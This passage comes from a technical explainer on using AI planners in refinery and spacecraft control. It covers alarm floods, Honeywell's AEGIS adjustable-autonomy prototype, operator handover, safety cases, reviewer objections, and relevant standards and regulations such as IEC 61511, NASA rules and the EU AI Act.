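| With two pumps running, the planner wrongly raises the feed from 72,000 barrels a day | 40 minutes until the heat exceeds the cooling | Yes |
| The orbiter turns its panels away from the Sun with 77 watt-hours in the battery | 46 minutes | Only during a radio contact |

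Because radio contacts can be hours apart, the orbiter's operators can change tomorrow's goals but can't rescue it from most sudden faults.

When there is time, people can add information the planner lacks. An operator may have heard about the change of crude, or could send a colleague to see whether the pump is turning. But the operator first has to notice that something is wrong.

### Alarm floods

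Krebsbach and Musliner (1998), in *Applying a Procedural and Reactive Approach to Abnormal Situations in Refinery Control*, describe the alarms operators face when a refinery unit goes wrong. A minor incident may set off dozens of alarms, and a major one can set off hundreds within a few seconds. During this "alarm flood", operators face scrolling lists of messages, panels full of red lights and loud horns. If an operator needs ten seconds to read each alarm and decide whether it matters, 300 alarms take 50 minutes.

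Alarm floods happen because engineers set each alarm separately, while one fault changes many quantities at once. If a pump on the example unit stopped, it would trigger alarms for its own flow, the total cooling flow, and the column's temperature and pressure, and then more on the units downstream. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that in the last 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

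A planner handles routine operation but tends to hand over control when the readings conflict or no plan satisfies the limits, which is also when the alarms start. The operator then takes over a unit in an unusual state, after hours or months of having little to do. In November 2026, Honeywell's chief executive, Vimal Kapur, estimated that hospitals, data centres and refineries run themselves "maybe 95%" and leave the exceptions to people, who he said can no longer keep up (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*). Honeywell sells a remedy for this problem, but its own researchers had described the problem almost thirty years earlier.

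### How AEGIS shared work with operators

In the late 1990s, Honeywell's research centre in Minneapolis developed AEGIS, the Abnormal Event Guidance and Information System, for refinery emergencies. It focused on the catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. Such a unit produces about a thousand readings and has a few hundred settings that an operator can change.

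The designers wanted to replace lists of alarms with a shorter account of which operating goals were under threat and which faults were likely. AEGIS was to respond to an upset in these steps:

1. A state estimator combines sensor data, recent control moves and people's observations into a list of suspected faults, each with a confidence value.
2. A goal setter chooses which of the threatened goals to deal with.
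3. The planner picks a procedure from a library, according to the goal and the state of the unit. There might be one procedure for lost air when the backup blower works and another for when it doesn't.
4. The executor carries out the steps, or asks people to, and checks that each one has had its intended effect.

*Adjustable Autonomy in Procedural Control for Refineries* (Musliner and Krebsbach, 1999) describes AEGIS, a system with adjustable autonomy, meaning that the division of work between software and operator can change while a procedure is running. For each step, AEGIS records who is responsible for it and whether the software is authorised to carry it out.

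| Responsible | Software authorised? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Yes | It carries out the step at once |
| Software | No | It displays "OK?" and waits for approval |
| Operator | Does not matter | It leaves the step to the operator and may watch the result and the clock |

Procedures contained smaller procedures, and people could set both facts at any level. For example, the response to a failed pump might include notifying staff, starting a backup pump and adjusting several valves. An operator could take over the valves and leave the rest to AEGIS. Engineers could authorise a procedure in advance if it was well tested and urgent, but most needed approval at the time. The "OK?" also appeared on every larger procedure that contained the step awaiting approval, so an operator looking only at the overview would still see it.

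An operator who takes responsibility for a step may act so slowly that the rest of the plan no longer fits the situation. The engineers could add a procedure to monitor the operator's progress. If the expected change doesn't appear in time, AEGIS can remind the operator, switch to another plan or, with advance authorisation, carry out the step itself. In the example unit, AEGIS would need this authorisation to cut the feed after a pump failure.

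### A novice's response and an expert's

Krebsbach and Musliner compare two ways to respond when a cracking unit loses part of the air it uses to burn carbon off its catalyst. Under the written procedure, the operator lowers the reactor temperature to 930°F, stops the two smaller feeds, cuts the main feed to 20,000 barrels a day and adds oxygen. This is safe but wasteful. The operator stops the smaller feeds mainly to concentrate on the main one.

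An experienced operator would keep some of the smaller feeds. The expert version calculates how much oxygen the unit has lost, replaces as much as the safety limit allows, and cuts each feed according to the carbon it brings in. AEGIS could do these calculations and keep more of the unit's output.

However, an operator who takes over halfway through the expert version has to balance three feeds instead of one, so the procedure that produces more is also harder to hand over. A sensible design would let the operator switch to the simpler procedure with one command, even though output would fall.

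### What Honeywell built and what it only proposed

Honeywell built a prototype of the goal-setting, planning and execution parts. It handled a variety of faults in a cracking unit's air supply on a detailed simulator that refineries used for training. Musliner and Krebsbach write that the prototype did not yet have the knowledge of "even a rookie" operator. The team also prepared procedures for field tests in refineries, but its papers from 1998, 1999 and 2005 give no figures for how the system performed there.

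The prototype could not show operators a complete plan because it chose the procedure for each goal only when it reached that goal. This kept its choices up to date but left operators with little idea of what would come next. To partly remedy this, programmers added plain-language notes to each procedure, and a display turned the notes into an outline that the operator could follow, approve or take over.

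Krebsbach and Musliner (2005), in *Projection and Reaction for Decision Support in Refineries*, look back at what went wrong:

- The US workplace-safety regulator could not approve plans that did not yet exist, and trainers could not print them out.
- Operators strongly resisted ticking off each task they had finished, so AEGIS could lose track of the plant. If someone closed a valve by hand, the temperature might not show it for 20 minutes.
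- AI specialists had written the procedures, and the plant's own staff worried about having to maintain them.

Krebsbach and Musliner proposed working out a whole plan in advance, assuming the most likely response to each action. The software would record those assumptions and revise only the affected steps if one proved wrong. This would have given the regulator and the trainers a complete plan to read. The team had also hoped that AEGIS would eventually tell operators apart and manage each one's workload, but the prototype distinguished only between itself and people in general.

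All three obstacles concern people's ability to follow and correct the system, and a better planning algorithm would not have removed them.

### The 2026 products

Honeywell now sells products with similar aims. Honeywell (2026) describes Experion Cognition, announced on 9 June, as a control-room platform that makes recommendations and "automated decisions" and acts on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. The company demonstrated it at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. The announcement doesn't specify which decisions an operator must approve.

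*Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) reports that the Borouge trials took place in 2025 in a live production environment. It estimates from these trials that if Borouge used the system more widely, it could increase efficiency by up to 20%, reduce downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%. Neither announcement reports how often operators took over, or whether a pump or sensor failed during the trials.

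Honeywell reports that in several pilots, the platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents. On the example unit, five minutes' warning of a pump failure would give the operator eight minutes to begin the cut instead of three, enough for the operator who needs four. But some failures may come without warning despite that average, such as a shaft snapping. Honeywell also doesn't report how many incidents the platform missed or how many predictions were false.

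The software has a smaller role at the Dangote refinery in Nigeria. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), the refinery is due to be the first to use Honeywell's Forge Plant Cognition, which helps engineers detect developing failures and recommends corrective actions. Honeywell projects gross benefits of more than $60 million a year at full capacity. The company does not guarantee this figure, which excludes the cost of installing the platform, according to EconoTimes' *Honeywell Estimates More Than $60 Million in Gross Annual AI Benefits* (2026).

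Honeywell has been most explicit about the operator's role in a related product for buildings, Forge Cognition. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* that the product has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, but that the company has not made the autonomous mode available. Honeywell's chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, expects people to stay in the loop for the next two to three years.

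Yokogawa, which supplied the AI systems at Yokkaichi and Fadhili, showed its latest products at the ADIPEC energy exhibition in November 2026. Waters's *Yokogawa showcases AI-enabled autonomous technologies at ADIPEC* lists sensor analytics, field robots, and AI for alarm rationalisation, which means deciding which alarms a plant needs and how urgent each one is.

| Product | What the software does | What people decide | Shown so far |
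|---|---|---|---|
| Experion Cognition, at Borouge | Recommends actions and makes some decisions | Not stated | Trial in live production, with estimated gains |
| Forge Plant Cognition, at Dangote | Detects problems and recommends actions | Whether to act on the recommendations | Projected savings |
| Forge Cognition, for buildings | Sorts alarms and gives advice | What to do, for now | Up to 90% fewer unnecessary alerts at one building |
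| Yokogawa's ADIPEC exhibits | Reviews alarms, analyses sensor data, inspects equipment | Not stated | No results given |

The alarm result comes from the security system at Nvidia's headquarters, where 90% to 95% of alarms had been false and eight or nine people per shift cleared them. Operators can open each alarm the software classified and mark whether they agree. This is a good way to find mistakes, but a refinery would need to know how many real alarms the software hid, and Honeywell has not given that figure.

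Honeywell's executives sound more cautious than its announcements. Kapur said in April that the company would probably build systems that are "more augmented and less autonomous". Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans'*, quotes Venkatarayalu as saying that customers "really demand 99.9999%" accuracy, while frontier models "could be at 85%". If a planner made one decision an hour, 85% accuracy would mean about 1,300 wrong decisions a year, and 99.9999% would mean about one every 114 years. The 85% is a remark about models in general, not a measurement of these products, but it helps explain why Honeywell wants people and a conventional control system around them.

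### What a handover display should contain

An operator who takes over needs a short account of the situation, on one screen, before reading any list of alarms. Suppose pump 3 on the example unit shows no flow and the executive has cut the feed to 72,000 barrels a day. The display could look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Present state | Feed 72,000 barrels a day; 36 MW of heat, 40 MW of cooling; pressure 0.7 bar above normal |
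| Suspected faults | Pump 3 failed (90%); pump 3's flow meter failed (10%) |
| Goals already reduced | Throughput down by 28,000 barrels a day |
| Time left | No deadline while both pumps run; if another fails, the safety system will stop the unit |
| If you switch the planner off | Feed stays at 72,000; automatic feed cut stays on; no new plans |

The time an operator has left to act must allow for the next fault as well as the present one. After one pump failure, the unit looks stable at 72,000 barrels a day, but an operator who can see that a second would shut it down may lower the feed to 67,000 or less while a colleague inspects the pump.

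Switching a planner off doesn't put the equipment into a safe state. Suppose an operator presses the button halfway through the feed cut, at 90,000 barrels a day. If the button also stops the executive, the basic controllers will hold the feed there, and the column will keep taking in 5 MW more heat than two pumps can remove. The button should therefore stop new plans but let a safety cut finish.

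As on the approval screen, the readings should come directly from the instruments, not from the planner's record, and each should show when it was taken. For the orbiter, the display should also show the time of the next radio contact, since no command can take effect before then.

### Lost skills and avoided errors

Much of the evidence on lost skill comes from aviation, where pilots have used autopilots for decades. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument.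 A refinery operator might likewise remember how to close a valve but struggle to predict what the column will do ten minutes later.

Over-reliance can appear much sooner. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some students a usually reliable computer aid during a simulated flight task. Those students did worse at monitoring than students without the aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Trained operators may do better than students, although the day operator at Texas City also trusted a wrong level reading and an alarm that failed to sound.

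Supporters of automation reply that people working without it make other mistakes, and the AEGIS team saw many. Operators have to remember to check whether an action has worked, perhaps much later, and they often forget. In several plants, binders of emergency procedures had sat untouched for years. Operators interpreted the same procedure differently, and the researchers saw this cause costly or dangerous misunderstandings. Staff who tried the prototype said its automatic checking of results was among its most useful features.

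Both arguments are sound, and they apply to different tasks. Software should check the effect of every action, because checking requires memory and patience, and automating it takes no skill away from the operator. Deciding what to do about an unfamiliar fault is a skill that fades without practice, so operators need regular chances to do it.

Honeywell's plans for Experion Cognition could make it harder for operators to take over. The company says the platform will let less experienced operators run plants with a veteran's knowledge and will widen each operator's responsibilities. That helps a refinery whose veterans are retiring, but if the platform fails, a less experienced operator will have more equipment to run by hand.

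### Drills, records and withdrawing authority

If a cooling pump on the example unit fails once in ten years and five crews share the shifts, each crew can expect to face a pump failure about once in 50 years. Crews will therefore have to get almost all their experience of pump failures from drills. A simulator like the one Honeywell used for AEGIS is enough for most drills, and Bailey reports in *Honeywell to provide digital services and operator training at Dangote Refinery* that the company is training operators there as well as supplying software. Crews should practise with the planner switched off, and also with the planner running but using the wrong pump count, which is harder to notice. They should also run the real unit by hand for a few shifts a year, at a feed rate low enough to leave time to correct mistakes.

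Drills can also test whether crew approval works as a safeguard. If a refinery's trainers mix 59 unsafe proposals in with ordinary ones and the crews refuse all 59, the trainers can be 95% confident that crews miss fewer than 1 in 20 unsafe proposals.

In normal operation, the refinery should record each plan, the readings behind it, the software version, and the time of every approval, refusal and takeover. An operator who approves 200 requests in a row, each within two seconds, is probably not checking them. The log should record completed actions automatically wherever a sensor can confirm them, because AEGIS's operators would not mark their own actions as completed.

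When the equipment, the crude, the planning model or the software changes, a named person needs to decide which tests and drills to repeat. That person should work at the plant and be able to read the planner's limits and procedures. Otherwise the refinery will have the maintenance problem that worried the staff who tested AEGIS.

The refinery should also decide in advance when the planner loses authority, as the Perseverance team did. On the example unit, any of these could return it to proposals that operators enter by hand:

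- The filter blocks a command that would have overheated the column.
- The measured heat differs from the planner's prediction by more than 3 MW for an hour.
- The unit falls back to a reduced rate twice in a month without a known cause.
- A crew fails a takeover drill, in which case the planner loses authority on that crew's shifts until it passes.

An operator should be able to withdraw the planner's authority at any time without asking a manager, even if the unit loses output. Restoring that authority can wait until engineers have found the cause of the problem.

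## Writing and judging the safety case

Before letting the planner set the example unit's feed rate, the refinery's managers have to decide whether the hazard analysis, the protection and the tests together justify doing so. Engineers set out the reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

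A safety case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "the column will not overheat after a pump failure". Engineers break this claim into smaller ones until they can check each one by test or calculation. The evidence consists of records such as test results, proofs and maintenance logs. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claims. The assumptions are what the engineers accept without proof in the case.

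A safety case needs an argument and stated assumptions as well as test reports. The planner's 299 simulated pump failures, for example, are good evidence only if they resemble real ones, and a reviewer will find that assumption more easily if the engineers have written it down. In *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a workshop series, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) conclude that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. They say it should state what it does not guarantee and how sensitive it is to changes in that context.

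### A short case for the example unit

The main claim is that overheating will rupture the column less than once in 100,000 years with the planner setting the feed rate. The case relies partly on the filter, the program outside the planner that checks the planner's commands and cuts the feed when a pump fails.

| | Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers have found the ways a feed command can overheat the column | Hazard studies of the unit and of each command | The studies used different methods |
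| 2 | The filter limits the pressure rise after a pump failure to 1 bar | Twelve tests on the unit with a pump stopped; the cut began within 1.5 minutes each time | The cut has to begin within 3 minutes |
| 3 | If the filter fails, the safety instrumented system and the relief valve still protect the column | Inspection and test records | Neither takes commands from the planner |
| 4 | The unit can keep running on two pumps | An eight-hour run at 70,000 barrels a day | The planned rate is 72,000 |
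| 5 | The planner rarely gives a dangerous command | A year without one at another refinery | Both refineries use the same software |

The case also lists its assumptions:

- The crude brings in 0.5 MW of heat per 1,000 barrels a day, and each pump removes 20 MW.
- A pump fails once in ten years.
- The pressure rises by 0.02 bar a minute for every megawatt of excess heat.
- The feed meter reads at most 10% low.

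### A reviewer's objections

The risks in the case add up to more than its own target allows. The unit only just met the target before the planner was added, and the lowest failure rate that IEC 61511 lets analysts assume for the planner nearly doubles the total. If the filter counts as a protection layer with the maximum factor of 10, the expected frequency falls to about once in 530,000 years. But the engineers now need a claim that the filter is independent of the planner and the safety system, which the table doesn't include.

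The reviewer then asks for the wiring drawings and finds that the planner and the safety instrumented system read the same temperature transmitter. Claim 3 covers only commands, so it doesn't address this. One low reading could both mislead the planner and disable the safety system. Even with the filter, a transmitter that fails this way once in 100 years would use up the whole target by itself, so the refinery has to fit a separate transmitter.

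In the tests behind claim 2, engineers stopped the pump at about 70,000 barrels a day, a rate at which two pumps can remove all the heat, so the pressure did not rise. They measured the delay before the cut but only calculated the pressure. At full rate, with a delay of 1.5 minutes, they expect a peak of 0.7 bar above normal. If the pressure rises by 0.03 bar a minute per megawatt instead of 0.02, the peak would be 1.05 bar above normal, which is over the limit.

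Engineers can check that figure without much risk. With the feed low, they partly close a valve in the cooling line until the column takes in 1 MW more heat than the cooling removes. After five minutes, the pressure should have risen by 0.1 bar. They can also rehearse the whole cut from 100,000 to 72,000 barrels a day with all three pumps running, to check that the valves can follow it.

Suppose the refinery has also started buying the lighter crude since the engineers wrote the case. Even three working pumps can't cool the column at full rate on this crude, so claims 2 and 4 no longer describe the unit. Hobbs and colleagues cite a NASA rule that engineers need to qualify a design for flight only once, provided it does not change. But a planner's software, planning model and surroundings may all change within a year. Engineers should therefore record the software version, the crude and the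 equipment beside each piece of evidence, so that they can find everything a change affects.

The evidence for claim 5 comes from a unit with more spare cooling. Suppose the other refinery's unit also takes in 50 MW, but has four pumps that can together remove 80 MW. After one pump fails, the other three can still remove 60 MW. The planner there never had to cut the feed, so its record without incidents is no evidence that it would cut the feed correctly on the example unit. A year of operation is also far too short to show that dangerous commands are as rare as the safety case requires. The record would be stronger evidence if it included real pump failures on a unit with similar margins.

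### Relying on the planner or on its protection

Claim 5 is about the planner's reliability, while claims 2 and 3 are about equipment that should keep the column safe even if the planner gives bad commands. Engineers can build a whole safety case on either kind of claim.

The argument that the planner itself is reliable needs evidence from proofs, tests and operation. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, match such evidence to the stages of a project. They suggest judging a whole system by its results on a set mission, and a learned component by measures such as how well it copes with a changed environment. They warn that accuracy on a test set can inspire too much confidence, because relying on it means assuming that most future data will resemble the data already collected. For example, the test set may not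 include a pump failure while a refinery is processing an unfamiliar crude oil.

This strategy works best for small, predictable planners, such as the one on Perseverance, whose designers proved that it always finishes. A large learned policy or language model usually has no comparable proof, and testing cannot last long enough to show that dangerous failures are rare enough. Developers must also gather at least some of the evidence again each time they retrain the model.

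The other strategy is to argue that the plant stays safe even when the planner is wrong. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes such a case for cars. A silent failure is a wrong output with no error message. The engineers claim that a separate monitor detects these failures and puts the car into a safe state, so they mainly have to verify the monitor and its response. Grosvenor and colleagues argue similarly and add that a learned model's confidence can't replace the independent check, because the model can assign high confidence to wrong outputs in conditions it has never encountered.

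For the example unit, this is the better strategy. The filter, the safety system and the relief valve are all much simpler than the planner, and their evidence remains valid when the planner's supplier releases a new version. However, "whatever the planner does" is too strong a claim, because each protection layer sometimes fails. If the planner gave ten dangerous commands a year, the column would rupture at a rate of

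10 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or ten times the target. The case therefore still needs a limit on how often the planner calls on its protection. The refinery's rules for withdrawing the planner's authority can enforce one, because a single blocked command of this kind is enough to trigger them.

### When stopping is not safe

Protection usually works by stopping equipment, so the second strategy fails when people depend on that equipment to keep running. Suppose a planner on a crewed spacecraft controls the fans that move air through the carbon dioxide filters. A monitor that switches off the fans after a suspicious command prevents the planner from damaging them, but the crew then slowly suffocates.

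The engineers would need a simple backup controller that keeps the fans running, and evidence that the backup is reliable. The planner's reliability would still matter. If the monitor hands over to the backup five times a year, and the backup fails to start 1 time in 1,000, the fans will stop about once every 200 years. Halving the handovers would halve that risk.

A lander may have no safe way to stop during its descent, and the same is true of a refinery unit that other units depend on. Engineers should check whether a safe stop exists for each hazard, because a plant can have one for some hazards and not for others.

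### Standards for process plants

Two standards already cover much of the example unit's protection. IEC 61508 sets general requirements for electronic safety systems, and manufacturers of safety equipment use it in many industries. IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants, including refineries and gas plants. Neither standard is a law, but a federal rule in the United States requires refineries to follow recognised good engineering practice, and companies commonly use IEC 61511 to show that they do. Britain's safety regulator also treats IEC 61511 as good practice, and British law requires the operators of the largest hazardous sites to submit a safety report, which resembles a safety case.

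These standards mainly govern the safety instrumented system, so a refinery can follow them closely and still have little evidence about its planner. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI inside the safety system to correct faults at the three highest of the standard's four safety levels.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC later published a technical report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The example unit belongs in the second group. The report describes methods and risks but sets no binding requirements.

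Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. Engineers are to use it together with the existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for part 1 from the German standards body DIN. ISO/IEC project records show that the examples in part 3 were still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. In October, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) still described the specification as under development.

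The hydrogen paper shows how engineers might use the approach. They first assign the AI system one of six usage levels. At level A1, it makes automated decisions inside a safety system. At level D, it is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two and constrained the AI system's behaviour. The researchers place their own system at level D. It predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread to help operators understand the situation, while a separate emergency shutdown system runs on conventional logic. At this level, engineers can use existing risk-reduction measures and can update the AI model during operation.

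The example unit's planner might also qualify for level D, but the refinery would have to do more to show this than it would for a program that only informs operators, because the planner changes the feed all day. Sharing a transmitter with the safety system would probably disqualify the planner until the refinery fitted a second one.

### Standards for spacecraft

NASA's rules bind its own projects and, through contracts, its suppliers. The agency's main software rules are NPR 7150.2, on software engineering, and NASA-STD-8739.8, on software assurance and safety. A separate standard for crewed missions includes HR-39, which requires crewed spacecraft to keep vital functions running without help from Earth. A safety case for the fans therefore cannot rely on stopping a function the crew needs to survive.

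The guidance to HR-39 lists the evidence that NASA looks for, including hazard reports, fault-tree analysis, test results, audits, and checks by an independent team. Testers must also exercise all safety-critical code, or the developers must justify any gap. The tests should meet modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software cuts the feed only if a pump's flow is zero, its motor is drawing low power, and the total cooling flow has fallen. These conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests meet the criterion.

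Test coverage of the code is good evidence for an executive or a filter, whose decisions are written in the code, but much weaker evidence for a neural network. A network's code consists mostly of multiplications and additions that run in the same order for every input, so a few tests can cover all of it while revealing almost nothing about the behaviour stored in the weights.

European space projects use standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). ECSS-E-ST-40 covers software engineering and ECSS-Q-ST-80 covers software product assurance. The standards become binding when a customer, such as ESA, includes them in a contract, and the customer can adapt them to the mission. The operators of the example orbiter would therefore need to check their contract to see which requirements apply.

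### Nuclear plants and infrastructure security

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assessed the gaps in its rules on AI in 2024. According to a summary by Grosvenor and colleagues, the Commission expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles. It also lists ways AI can fail, such as rare inputs, conditions that differ from the training data, and the lack of a "test oracle", an independent source of the right answer. On the example unit, testers can calculate the cooling limit, so they have an oracle for it, but they have none for the best feed rate on a crude that nobody has processed before.

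The assessment concerns American nuclear plants and is not binding. Nuclear operators still have to meet the existing regulations, even where the assessment found gaps in them. Grosvenor and colleagues also report that the commission anticipates autonomous operation in its proposed 2026 rule for microreactors, known as Part 57.

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US, Australia, Britain and Germany, published joint guidance for all kinds of critical infrastructure. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, is for owners and operators who add AI to the systems that control physical equipment. CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025) reports that the first principle is to understand the particular risks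 of AI in these systems.

Two of the risks CISA names apply directly to the example unit. Models of the process can drift over time, as the planner's does when the crude changes, and people or software can bypass safety processes. The guidance is voluntary, but a reviewer could reasonably ask a refinery how it has dealt with both risks.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it covers only some kinds of critical infrastructure. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management or operation of digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. High-risk systems must meet requirements for accuracy, risk management and human oversight, among others.

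The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) counts software as a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by triggering a safe stop. Software that only improves efficiency or cost does not qualify. An EU country must also have officially designated the operator as critical. The gas category includes plants that refine and treat natural gas, but a footnote excludes oil refineries.

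The example unit's planner would therefore fall outside this part of the act. A similar planner used only to save energy at a designated gas plant in Europe would probably also fall outside it, especially since assessors following the draft would consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. An AI system that performed the emergency feed cut itself would probably be covered. Requiring an operator's approval would not change the classification, nor would splitting one high-risk system into several modules.

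This reasoning resembles the second strategy for a safety case and has the same weakness. An optimiser can cause an accident even if nobody intended it as a safety component. If the gas plant's planner pushes the equipment beyond its limits every week, the independent protection has to work every week. The draft's test focuses on what an AI system protects, so it may leave out a system that creates the danger.

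The draft is also hard to apply to maintenance. It counts AI that detects the need for maintenance as a safety component if skipping that maintenance could lead directly to physical harm. But it excludes a tool that predicts maintenance on gas pipelines, because the tool does not directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems still work independently. An operator would have to argue which description fits its system.

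According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. The draft is not binding, but national authorities will probably consider it. Some AI systems outside the infrastructure category can still be high-risk if they are safety components of products covered by EU product law.

The obligations have not yet taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the act so that the rules for high-risk infrastructure systems apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. By that update, only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.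 Companies that follow such standards are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the act.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those used by public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption rewards companies for installing a system early and then leaving its design alone. It could also lead to disputes about whether retraining a planner counts as a significant change.

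| Rule or guidance | What it covers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Electronic safety systems; process plants | Not by themselves, but regulators and contracts rely on them |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in or around safety functions | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | The same, with requirements | Still in development |
| NASA's software rules and HR-39 | NASA projects; HR-39 only for crewed spacecraft | Yes, for those projects |
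| ECSS software standards | European space projects | When a contract includes them |
| US nuclear regulator's 2024 assessment | AI in American nuclear plants | No |
| Joint guidance of December 2025 | AI in industrial control systems | No |
| EU AI Act, infrastructure category | AI safety components at designated operators | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |

### Confirmation bias

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The official *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown for decades.

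Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, sees this as a general weakness of the method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have analysts try to show that it is unsafe. In the example unit's tests, engineers who wanted to support claim 2 stopped a pump at 70,000 barrels a day, where the test was safe and likely to succeed. Engineers trying to disprove the claim would have asked what happens at 100,000, or when the feed valve sticks halfway through the cut.

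Supporters of safety cases reply that an independent reviewer can do this work. Independent review helps only if the reviewer has the time and access needed to check the case and the authority to reject it. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had not checked it properly.

A refinery can estimate how much its reviewers miss by having two of them work separately. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws, so the 10 are probably about half of the total, which would be

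12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the two reviewers found 16 flaws, so about four more probably remain. This estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to notice the same flaws, so one of them should come from outside the refinery and its suppliers.

Another reply is to write the doubts into the case. In Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, engineers record each reason why a claim might be false, called a defeater. They must then refute it, fix the problem or openly accept the remaining risk. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies the method to cars. In the example unit's case, the defeater "the pressure may rise faster than 0.02 bar a minute per megawatt" would stay open until engineers had measured the rate. Recording doubts this way makes awkward ones harder to forget, but it doesn't help with doubts nobody has raised.

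Engineers can also correct a safety case with data from operation. *ARC-2* (2026), a paper on keeping systems compliant as they change, draws on an earlier proposal for "dynamic safety cases", which engineers keep up to date throughout a system's life. For the example unit, engineers could use the filter's log to find how often the planner gives dangerous commands, and maintenance records to find how often the pumps fail.

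Failures change such a safety case much faster than failure-free operation does. If the case assumes that pumps fail once in ten years on average, the chance of two or more failures in one year is only about 0.5%. Two failures in the first year would therefore be a strong reason to doubt that rate, and to return the planner to a lower stage of authority while engineers recalculate the risk. A year without a failure would change very little, because it had a 90% chance of happening anyway.
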